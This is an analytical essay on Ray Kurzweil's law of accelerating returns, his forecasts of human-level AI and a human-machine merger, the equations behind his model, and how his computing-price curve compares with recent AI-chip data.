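# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the predicted merger of humans with machine intelligence

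## The prediction and the argument for it

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He counts technology as such a process, one that grew out of biological evolution and now continues it. From the law he predicts that computers will match human intelligence by about 2029, that people will start joining their brains to machine intelligence in the 2030s, and that by the 2040s most of a person's thinking will be nonbiological, meaning that it runs on manufactured hardware. Around 2045 he expects the Singularity, his name for a period when technical change is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He expects people and machines to have become one civilization by then, so he does not expect machines to displace humanity.

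Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. He grew up in Queens, New York, gathered surplus electronics at twelve to build his own computing devices and, as MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) records, belonged to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's class of 1970. According to the biographical note to an article by Kurzweil (2000), he was the principal developer of the first software to read print in any typeface, the flatbed scanner, the text-to-speech synthesizer, a synthesizer for orchestral music, and speech recognition with a large vocabulary. He received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that he concluded in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers cannot make them work. He therefore began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were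 improving, so that he could design products for the world in which they would go on sale.

His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with machines reaching human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050, and he found it hard to look past that point. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was his attempt to do so. He stated the law itself, with its equations, and outlined the merger in the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001). The 2005 book makes the same case at much greater length. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) deals with the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, updates the forecast and places the added intelligence in the cloud.

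### The basic terms

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil assumes that a human brain has 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells, with an average of 1,000 connections each. These connections are synapses, the junctions across which one neuron signals to another, and he assumes that each performs 200 calculations per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), the unit in which he measures both brains and computers. He has since given lower figures. The questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* put it at 10¹⁶, and in a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he spoke of about a trillion, or 10¹².

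Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, and linear when it gains a constant amount. The difference is easy to miss early on. In Kurzweil's example, lily pads cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner leaves on vacation, and seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase) they cover all of it. The best-known exponential trend in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, observed in the 1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one episode in a longer history. He calls shrinking transistors a paradigm, meaning a single method of solving a technical problem, and he expects that when a paradigm reaches its limit, another will replace it.

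In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function grows past every finite bound, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Kurzweil borrows the term, but in his Singularity the growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people without enhancement.

Kurzweil uses "the merger" to mean the joining of human brains to machine intelligence until most of a person's thinking is nonbiological. In the 2005 book, he makes it the fifth of six "epochs" of evolution. It follows physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology, and comes before a last epoch in which intelligence spreads through the universe. He is not quite consistent about how the merger relates to the Singularity. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 talk, he described the Singularity as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". In the 2005 questions and answers, he calls the merger "just the precursor" and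 says the Singularity begins only when nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself faster than unenhanced people can follow. The 2005 usage is more helpful because it allows the merger to start years before the Singularity.

Uploading, which Kurzweil calls "downloading" in his essay, is another separate idea. It means scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run that person's mind on a computer. Someone could merge without uploading, by adding hardware to a living brain. Kurzweil expects people to do both.

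### The dates, and which of them moved

Kurzweil has been giving dates for the same three events since around the turn of the century. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book, lists his forecast for brain implants, and he wrote about the second half of the twenty-first century in *The Web Within Us*, an article from the same year. The claim that he gave the 2029 date in 1999 comes from his own recollection in the Science Friday interview. His 2024 description of the interface comes from a passage of his new book quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

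| Stated in | Human-level machine intelligence | Machines joined to the brain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2029 | Neural implants in most people in the 2020s | No clear distinction between human and machine intelligence by the second half of the century |
| 2001 | Within 30 years, possibly much sooner | Nanorobots around 2030 | Just before mid-century |
| 2005 | End of the 2020s | Nanotechnology mature in the 2020s; nonbiological thinking predominant in the 2030s | 2045 |
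| 2024 | 2029, probably sooner | Interfaces that vastly expand the neocortex, around 2045 | 2045 |

The date for human-level intelligence has hardly shifted, apart from the looser wording of 2001, and 2045 has stood since 2005. The interface has slipped. In 1999 Kurzweil had most people carrying enhancing implants in the 2020s, before machines caught up with them. In the 2024 book he has people building the interface "aided by superhuman AI", which puts the machines first. (His 2045 is a date for a vastly enlarged neocortex, so it leaves room for earlier and cruder devices in the 2030s.)

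Kurzweil bases the year 2045 on a calculation about computing power. He estimates that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why a factor of a billion should mark any particular event, and why what he predicts for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. That objection seems right, and 2045 makes more sense as the latest date for some great disruption than as a forecast of when it starts.

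### Good, Vinge and Moravec

Other writers had reached similar conclusions before Kurzweil, though they did not all mean the same thing. He quotes or summarises three of them in his 2005 book.

The mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. His argument does not depend on a century-long trend in computing, and it does not require people to take part in what follows the first such machine, which he called the last invention that humanity need ever make.

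Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his version to a NASA-organized symposium in 1993. The cause is again the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which creates still more intelligent entities on ever shorter timescales. Vinge compared the coming break with the one between humans and the lower animals, and he described a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Kurzweil accepts the acceleration and, like Vinge, thinks enhanced humans could take part. Vinge's paper lists close links between people and computers among the routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil is more confident about the outcome. He expects the intelligence that emerges to continue to represent human civilization, and he thinks people can already say something useful about life after the change.

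The roboticist Hans Moravec is closer to Kurzweil in method and dates. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued from the progress of robotics that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the 21st century, and in *Robot* (1999) he described the robots of the 2040s as "evolutionary heirs" that learn human skills and share human values. But he expected these machines to succeed humanity as separate beings, whereas Kurzweil expects humans to merge with them.

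### The argument in seven premises

Kurzweil's case can be divided into seven premises, though he does not present it as a numbered proof. Premises 1 to 3 are about building a machine intelligence, and premise 4 is about attaching it to people. Premises 5 and 6 are needed for the result to count as those same people, still conscious. Premise 7 rules out an opponent.

1. Computing per dollar keeps growing exponentially. By the count in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing, so the growth rate was itself growing. He grants that shrinking transistors on flat chips will stop working as a method, by 2019 at the latest, and expects three-dimensional circuits to take over. On this path $1,000 buys the processing power of one human brain around 2023 and that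 of the whole human race around 2049.

2. Scanning improves fast enough to reveal how the brain works. Kurzweil puts brain scanning on the same kind of curve, with resolution and bandwidth doubling each year. One route is to freeze a brain and examine it one very thin slice at a time; another is to wait for sharper scanners outside the skull. The most practical route, in his view, is from the inside. By about 2030 billions of nanorobots (robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which he calls "nanobots") would travel through the brain's capillaries, record every relevant feature at close range and send the data out over a wireless network. He compares doubts about this with early doubts about the human genome project, which critics thought would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines.

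3. That knowledge supplies the software of machine intelligence. Raw speed is not enough, and Kurzweil says so plainly. What engineers would take from the scans is the brain's methods, region by region, without copying every connection. He considers this manageable because the genome that specifies the initial brain holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and because the wiring within each region is highly repetitive. His working example is Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system, which can locate and identify sounds. A machine with the brain's methods would keep the advantages that computers already have: speed, exact memory, and the ability to copy a learned skill to another machine in seconds. In 2005 Kurzweil dated effective models of the whole brain to the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade he expected a computer to pass the Turing test,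 in which a machine must converse so well that judges take it for a human.

4. Nanorobots or another interface join brains to it in the 2030s. People would inject or swallow the nanorobots, which would take up positions in the capillaries and exchange signals with nearby neurons without touching them. In 2001 Kurzweil pointed to "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute that could detect a neuron's firing, cause it or suppress it. A surgical implant sits in one place or a few; billions of nanorobots could work throughout the brain, making new connections, blocking old ones and adding whole nonbiological networks. After that the arithmetic favours the machine part. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ cps and will go on doing so, while the nonbiological side at least doubles in power every year.

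5. The nonbiological part can have a mind. A person whose thinking had mostly moved onto hardware without experience would be mostly absent, however clever the behaviour. So the hardware has to be capable of subjective experience. Kurzweil accepts that no objective test can detect consciousness in anything. He predicts that people will nonetheless believe machines that claim to be conscious, because the machines will have all the emotional cues that persuade us about one another, and he adds that this is "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

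6. The enlarged or uploaded person is still the same person. In the 2005 book Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist". The particles in a human body change within weeks, and what lasts is their arrangement, much as the ripple around a rock lasts while the water runs through it. If identity lies in the pattern, then new material need not end the person, whether it is biological or not. Kurzweil raises the awkward case himself in the 2001 essay. Suppose that somebody scans him in his sleep, builds the copy, and then tells him that his old brain is no longer required. He would wish the new Ray well and deny being him.

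7. No intelligence left outside the merger is strong enough to be a rival. Kurzweil writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", since their designs will derive from human brains and much of their intelligence will operate inside human bodies. People who decline enhancement will experience the new intelligences as devoted servants, which meet every human need with a trivial share of their capacity. The possibility of a hostile system does come up in the questions and answers of 2005. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, Kurzweil replies that it would have to be a still more intelligent AI, and he appeals to history, in which, he says, the civilization with the most advanced technology prevails.

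## The law of accelerating returns and its equations

Premises 1 to 3 assume that exponential improvement will continue for decades, and the law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's reason for thinking so. In the 2001 essay, he divides the law into several claims about evolutionary processes in general.

Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up exponentially because the results of each stage help produce the next. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results and build on them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and wired them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out most of the details of the next design. The "returns" of the process, among which he lists speed, cost-effectiveness and overall power, also rise exponentially. As they rise, people invest more in the process, which raises the growth rate itself. He calls the result double exponential growth, because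 the rate of exponential growth also rises exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking.

Kurzweil also holds that evolution increases "order", which *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) defines as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a program that picks stocks. More data or complexity does not necessarily mean more order. A simple theory, for example, can replace two complicated ones and fit its purpose better. The definition is sensible but has no unit, and checking that order has risen exponentially since the first cells would require a scale that covers both a bacterium and a telephone. Kurzweil instead cites how long each milestone took. By his count, the first cells took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and fire, the wheel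 and stone tools tens of thousands. The pattern is striking, but it depends on which milestones are included.

One objection is that exponential growth exhausts the resources it depends on, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded": its own growing order, which supplies better tools, and the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. These options come from mutation and changing environments in biology, and from ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing but does not expect it to approach that limit this century. His answer is stronger for ideas than for the other inputs that chips require, such as money, electricity and engineers. Kurzweil's own account of rising investment implies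 that chips require more of these every year.

### How a chain of S-curves makes an exponential

In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. It grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off as the method nears its limit. He claims that this levelling off prompts the next paradigm, whose own S-curve begins where the last one flattens. He does not claim that any one technology grows exponentially forever.

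Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 US census. Relay machines broke German codes in the Second World War, a vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, and computers with individual transistors flew in the first space launches. The fifth paradigm is integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, and Moore's law describes only this one. Kurzweil gives the most detail about the change from tubes to transistors. In a talk published by Edge, he says engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors were already used in radios and other small niches. He expects three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way, because investors fund a successor once they can see the end of the current method.

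A series of S-curves does not necessarily add up to an exponential, because that depends on the size and timing of the successive gains, which the S-shape does not determine. Suppose each paradigm improves performance about a thousandfold over twenty years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so performance doubles every two years on average, and the series follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart (where equal distances stand for equal multiples). If the next paradigm takes forty years to make the same gain, the doubling time stretches to four years. If no successor appears, growth stops. Kurzweil's account of investors looking ahead gives a reason to expect successors, but no reason to expect them on schedule.

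The evidence that a new technology arrives in time to replace one that is reaching its limits comes from four transitions in one industry, computing. LessWrong's review of *The Singularity Is Near* points to transport, where decades of very fast progress gave way to decades of stagnation. That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim in the 2001 essay that the law applies to "all of technology".

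### The equations

Kurzweil turned the argument into a small model of computing in 2001 and gave a cleaner version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book. The model has three variables. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them, and t is time. He starts by making computer power proportional to knowledge:

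V = c₁W

He then lets knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computer power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is just c₁ times W, so it doubles at the same fixed intervals.

This is ordinary exponential growth, and Kurzweil thought the data showed more. When he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart, the points bent upwards instead of lying on a straight line. He therefore added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

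N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources multiplied by computer power, dW/dt = c₂NV, which becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

To solve this, divide both sides by W. The left side is then the rate of change of the natural logarithm of W, and integrating from 0 to t gives

ln(W/W₀) = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

One exponential now sits inside another, so this is a true double exponential. (The 2001 essay claimed as much for a formula that did not deliver it. There Kurzweil raised a constant to a multiple of t and then raised the result to another multiple of t. That multiplies out to a constant raised to a multiple of t², and its growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

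Kurzweil matches a curve of this shape to the twentieth-century machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve rises from one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000, while its doubling time falls from 4.1 years to 1.2 years. Kurzweil extends the curve to get his dates of 2023 for one brain and 2049 for the whole human race. In a note in the 2001 essay, he says that from 2000 onwards he also counts the simpler kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. That change alone brings the dates forward by about six years.

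The curve has the shape that the model predicts, but it fits badly with the cause that Kurzweil proposes. The fitted curve requires c₄, the growth rate of resources in the model, to be about 1.2 percent a year (the natural logarithm of 3.4, divided by 100). At that rate, spending on computing would have roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005. Yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. If that growth had fed into knowledge as the equation requires, computing would have accelerated much faster than it did. Much of the extra effort must have produced less than a proportional gain.

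The contents of W are also open to question. The equation dW/dt = c₂V treats knowledge as something that computers produce in proportion to their speed. The mathematician Liao (2026), in *Accelerating Returns and the Qualitative Engine for Science*, argues that accelerating returns apply most naturally to execution and infrastructure. He thinks discovery often depends instead on the ability to see that a framework is inadequate and what should replace it. This distinction matters for the law because replacing an exhausted paradigm is a step of this kind, and Kurzweil's equations have no term for it.

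### The exponent that decides the outcome

The model gives exponential growth because Kurzweil makes new knowledge exactly proportional to existing knowledge. A more general version is

dW/dt = W^a

where the exponent a measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. (The constant is 1 here, to keep the algebra short.) If a is not 1, separating the variables and integrating gives

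W = [W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)t]^(1/(1−a))

When a is greater than 1, the term in t is negative. The bracket shrinks to zero at a finite time, T = W₀^(1−a)/(a−1), and W goes to infinity there. This would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. When a is less than 1, the bracket grows steadily and W rises only as a power of time, with doublings that take longer and longer. Starting from W₀ = 1, small changes in a make an enormous difference:

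| Exponent a | W at t = 5 | W at t = 10 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | Like t² |
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 | Like t¹⁰ |
| 1 | 148 | 22,026 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | Infinite | Reaches infinity at t = 10 |

Kurzweil works out the case where *a* is greater than 1 and rejects it. He writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and that the trends match a double exponential. He does not work out the case where *a* is less than 1. He regards simple proportionality as already conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so a better circuit and a better algorithm together give the product of their gains. This is a fair point about how innovations combine once engineers have them, but it doesn't address how hard the next one is to find, which *a* also has to account for.

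He also offers a second route to the double exponential. In a network of n users, he reasons, each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of n, so the whole network is worth about n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Substituting u = ln W turns this into du/dt = 1 + u, so u grows exponentially and W grows double exponentially. The solution Kurzweil prints, W = exp(e^t), solves the equation without its first term, but the conclusion still holds. That conclusion depends entirely on the rule used to value a network. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, valued a network at n², and a growth term of W² would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil thinks Metcalfe's rule overstates the value, since an internet twice as large is not worth twice as much to him. He may well be right about the internet, but that is a weak basis for a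 law about all knowledge.

Diminishing returns can also produce an exponential trend if spending grows fast enough. Suppose a is less than 1 and resources grow at a rate c, so that dW/dt = e^(ct) · W^a. In the long run W then grows like e^(ct/(1−a)), an ordinary exponential that appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. From the chart alone, no one could tell this apart from Kurzweil's first model, in which knowledge feeds on itself with constant resources. If resources stop growing, however, W continues to grow exponentially in his model but only as a power of time in the other. Findings of falling research productivity therefore bear directly on the law.

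### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year, while the rate of paradigm shift, his term for the overall pace of technical innovation, doubles every decade. His best-known figure, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, is based on the slower rate.

Take the pace of progress in 2000 as one "year of progress" per calendar year. If the pace doubles every ten years, then t years later it is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the area under that curve:

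(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

To get about 20,000, one has to credit each decade with the pace it reaches only at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would raise the smooth total, so the gap between 14,800 and 20,000 is not a serious problem. His shorter-range figures are less careful. He writes that a century of progress will take 25 calendar years, but steady doubling gives only about 67 years of progress in that time. In the same passage, he says that twenty years of progress will take fourteen years and the next twenty will take seven. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd. His objection holds if each step really takes half as long as the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28 and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the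 pace instead doubles every decade, the steps take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, shrinking more gently, and progress stays finite.

Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, supposes that a "year of progress" must relate to human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and then extends the curve backwards. Doubling every decade is growth of about 7 percent a year, and in any such series the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. Progress from 1992 to 2002 would then equal all progress from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. Kurzweil can reply that the ten-year doubling is only the current pace and that change used to accelerate more slowly. This only partly answers the objection, because by his own count the whole twentieth century amounts to 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and the decade after 2000 would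 amount to 14. It is hard to think of a measure of human achievement on which ten years come so close to a century that included antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

Kurzweil points to how quickly people take up a new technology. He says the printing press took about a century to spread, while mobile phones and the web took a few years. Adoption time can at least be measured, but assuming that it halves every decade gives strange results. If a major shift took four years in 2000, it would take about a day and a half in 2100 and would have taken some 4,000 years in 1900.

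Kurzweil recognizes that unaided people could not keep up with shifts that fast, but he says the trend will continue because nonbiological intelligence will take over the work. Nearly all of the projected progress comes late in the century. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his talks, he expected 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, so half of it would come in the last decade. On the smooth curve, about 98 percent of the century's total falls after 2045. The 20,000-year figure cannot be evidence that machine intelligence will arrive, because Kurzweil has to assume its arrival to get that figure.

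### What kind of law it is

The law of accelerating returns and Moore's law make different claims, though people often treat the first as a grander name for the second. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil's computing trend measures speed per dollar, starts with mechanical calculators and includes improvements in computer design as well as smaller parts. The law of accelerating returns is his explanation of that trend, which he attributes to a tendency of evolution itself. Randy Isaac, who headed basic science at IBM, preferred to explain Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals", meaning that chip makers hit the target because they had all agreed to aim at it.

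"The law" can mean a regularity in the history of computing prices, a causal model of that history, or a thesis about evolution from the first cells onwards. Each needs separate evidence. The regularity is the most secure, and one can accept it without the rest of the theory. The causal model gives a believable mechanism, but its equations fit only if resources grow implausibly slowly, and other equations produce similar curves. The thesis about evolution lacks an agreed measure of progress and is very hard to refute. If a technology stalls, its S-curve may have flattened for good, or the next paradigm may be about to arrive, and Kurzweil sets no time limit after which a stall would count against him.

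He has nevertheless written very confidently about the law. In the second chapter of the 2005 book he calls the continuing acceleration of technology its "inevitable result", and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) accordingly presents the law as a claim to have proved that the Singularity must come. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary, reprinted the older text with its double exponential and its 200 centuries of progress. His 2024 book is more modest. It defines the law as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. It describes the long trend in computing as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which is ordinary rather than double exponential growth, with a doubling about every sixteen months.

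The narrower version is easier to defend, and it may be enough for premise 1, since a forecaster can cautiously extend a price trend without knowing its cause. Premises 2 and 3 need more support because they extend the trend from computing to brain scanning, and then to understanding what the scans show. A century of falling computer prices is not evidence about either. Kurzweil has to show separately that both improve exponentially, or that his causal model holds well beyond the industry he drew it from.

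## How the computing forecasts and other dated predictions turned out

The falling price of computing is the best-documented part of Kurzweil's case. His fitted curve gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 should buy in any year, including 1.1 × 10¹⁶ in 2023 and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ in 2026, with a doubling time of ten and a half months. Enough data now exist to test both the level and the pace. His other dated forecasts are harder to check, but volunteers have scored nearly three hundred of them.

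### The curve against real chips

A fair test needs a rule for what counts as a calculation. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits (the precision), and they perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the computing in AI. It uses 32-bit precision but notes that AI training typically runs at lower precision and is therefore faster. Low precision is the better choice here because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that neural networks use.

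Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks computing, puts the growth in AI-chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023. To compare chips that work at different precisions, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² of these "bit-operations" per second, which works out to about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, nearly 300 times as much.

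Most AI chips have no single list price, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, cost about $26,000 in 2025 and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. The newer GB300 performs 2.33 times as many operations per second per dollar.

| What $1,000 buys | Calculations per second | Year when Kurzweil's curve reached that level |
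|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve for 2025 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹³ | 2016 |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 |
| Google TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2018 |

These comparisons mostly overstate how much computing the real chips deliver per dollar. They use peak speeds from specification sheets and leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. Google's chip looks especially cheap because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. However, if Kurzweil's constant dollars are those of about 2000, each bought nearly twice as much as a 2025 dollar, and adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfall to roughly 150-fold.

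Kurzweil's latest data point is also far below his curve. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he put the newest entry on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second (cps) per constant dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000, about an eightieth of what his curve gives for 2023. He still said that computing was "right on that track" for human-level machines in 2029, because he had always expected to need about a trillion calculations per second. He seems to have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ cps per $1,000, which is a twentieth of the target he set in 2001. Computing would reach that level in about 2028, after about three more doublings at the average pace of his chart, so he is on schedule for the lower target.

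The pace has also fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. Epoch's 49 percent a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, about twice as long as the curve requires. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, so even its fast end is too slow. The estimate covers only three years, and the gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the pace was similar over a longer period. According to Epoch, a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, while Kurzweil's curve rises about 775-fold over those nine years. In an earlier study of GPUs, Epoch found even slower improvement, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.95 years for the top models and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used.

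Kurzweil was therefore right that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, but wrong that the rate would keep increasing. An ordinary exponential would have been more accurate, and the errors in his accelerating forecast grow quickly. He predicted in the 2001 essay that $1,000 of computing would match around a thousand human brains by 2030, though the curve itself gives about 140. On Epoch's trend, it would match about a twentieth of one brain.

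### What "one human brain" of computing means

All these comparisons depend on Kurzweil's figure for the brain, which is a count of events multiplied by an assumed cost for each. His 2001 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ cps treats each signal across a connection between neurons as one calculation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he distinguishes two levels of detail. About 10¹⁶ cps would be enough for what he calls functional simulation, in which a program does the job of each brain region without copying its cells. To simulate the important behaviour of every neuron and connection, he estimates:

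10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ cps

The difference is in the last factor, the number of calculations per signal. In the detailed simulation, each signal takes a thousand calculations instead of one.

Kurzweil uses the lower figure for his dates. That makes sense for the machine described in premise 3, which borrows the brain's methods. Uploading a particular person would presumably need closer to 10¹⁹, because a functional simulation may leave out the details that distinguish one person from another.

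Neither number measures thinking, since a machine could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second on tasks unlike anything a brain does. The count also ignores memory and communication, which Epoch cautions can hold a chip well below its peak speed. Both would matter a great deal in a program that had to keep 100 trillion connections up to date. Kurzweil calls his 2001 figure "conservatively high", and the true requirement for human-level intelligence could be much lower. His method can't show how much lower, because it estimates the brain's activity rather than the computation needed to achieve the same results.

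### How much an error in the brain figure matters

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil answers that the exact figure hardly matters. Estimates that were too high or too low by orders of magnitude would move his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". The reasoning is simple. If computing doubles at a steady rate, an error in the target delays the date by

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

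A thousandfold error takes about ten doublings to make up. On Kurzweil's curve, where doubling times keep shrinking, computing reaches 10¹⁶ cps per $1,000 near the end of 2022 and 10¹⁹ in the middle of 2031. Moving from the functional figure (10¹⁶) to the detailed one (10¹⁹) would therefore add just under nine years on his curve, but many more at the rates Epoch has measured.

| Rate of improvement | Doubling time | Delay from a thousandfold error |
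|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve from 2022 | Under 11 months, and falling | 8.6 years |
| AI chips sold since 2023 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| GPUs typical of machine-learning research | 2.07 years | 21 years |
| Top GPUs | 2.95 years | 29 years |

If the slower doubling in Epoch's recent trend continued, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations per second in about 2035, twelve years later than Kurzweil predicted, and 10¹⁹ in about 2052.

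The delay does less harm to the merger in the 2030s than one might expect. At the average price of late 2025, chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations per second cost about $57,000. That is a lot for a household, but it is the price of an expensive car, and on the same trend it falls to a few thousand dollars by 2033. If people cannot extend their brains in the 2030s, the price of functional computing power is unlikely to be the reason. (At 10¹⁹ the bill is $57 million, so a detailed upload is another matter.)

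Epoch's slower trend weakens the argument for 2045 far more. In the 2005 appendix Kurzweil notes that the world already spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing and concludes that nonbiological intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before mid-century. On his curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of the whole human race around 2049, so a trillion dollars buys a billion times that. On Epoch's trend, $1,000 in 2045 buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a trillion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶. Kurzweil puts the capacity of the human race at 10²⁶, so the machines bought that year would have about four times the capacity of all human brains. Across Epoch's interval, that multiple ranges from half to about twenty. Spending could rise well beyond a trillion dollars, but not by enough to restore a factor of a billion.

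### Why AI did not have to wait for cheaper chips

This shortfall has not obviously delayed machine intelligence, because developers spent more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's curve, but most of that growth also comes from larger orders.

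The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By Kurzweil's estimates, that equals about 300,000 human brains at the functional level, or about 300 at the detailed level. Machines may still lack other things a mind needs, but at least one organization already has far more raw computing than his estimates require for one mind.

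This makes the 2029 date more plausible but is a problem for the theory behind it. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he got the date right because he had a graph of price-performance. The graph was wrong by two orders of magnitude, and companies made up the difference by buying more machines. His growth model does include rising resources, but only as a slow influence on the price of computing. Growth from buying more machines depends on investors in a way that a price trend does not, and it can stop much more abruptly.

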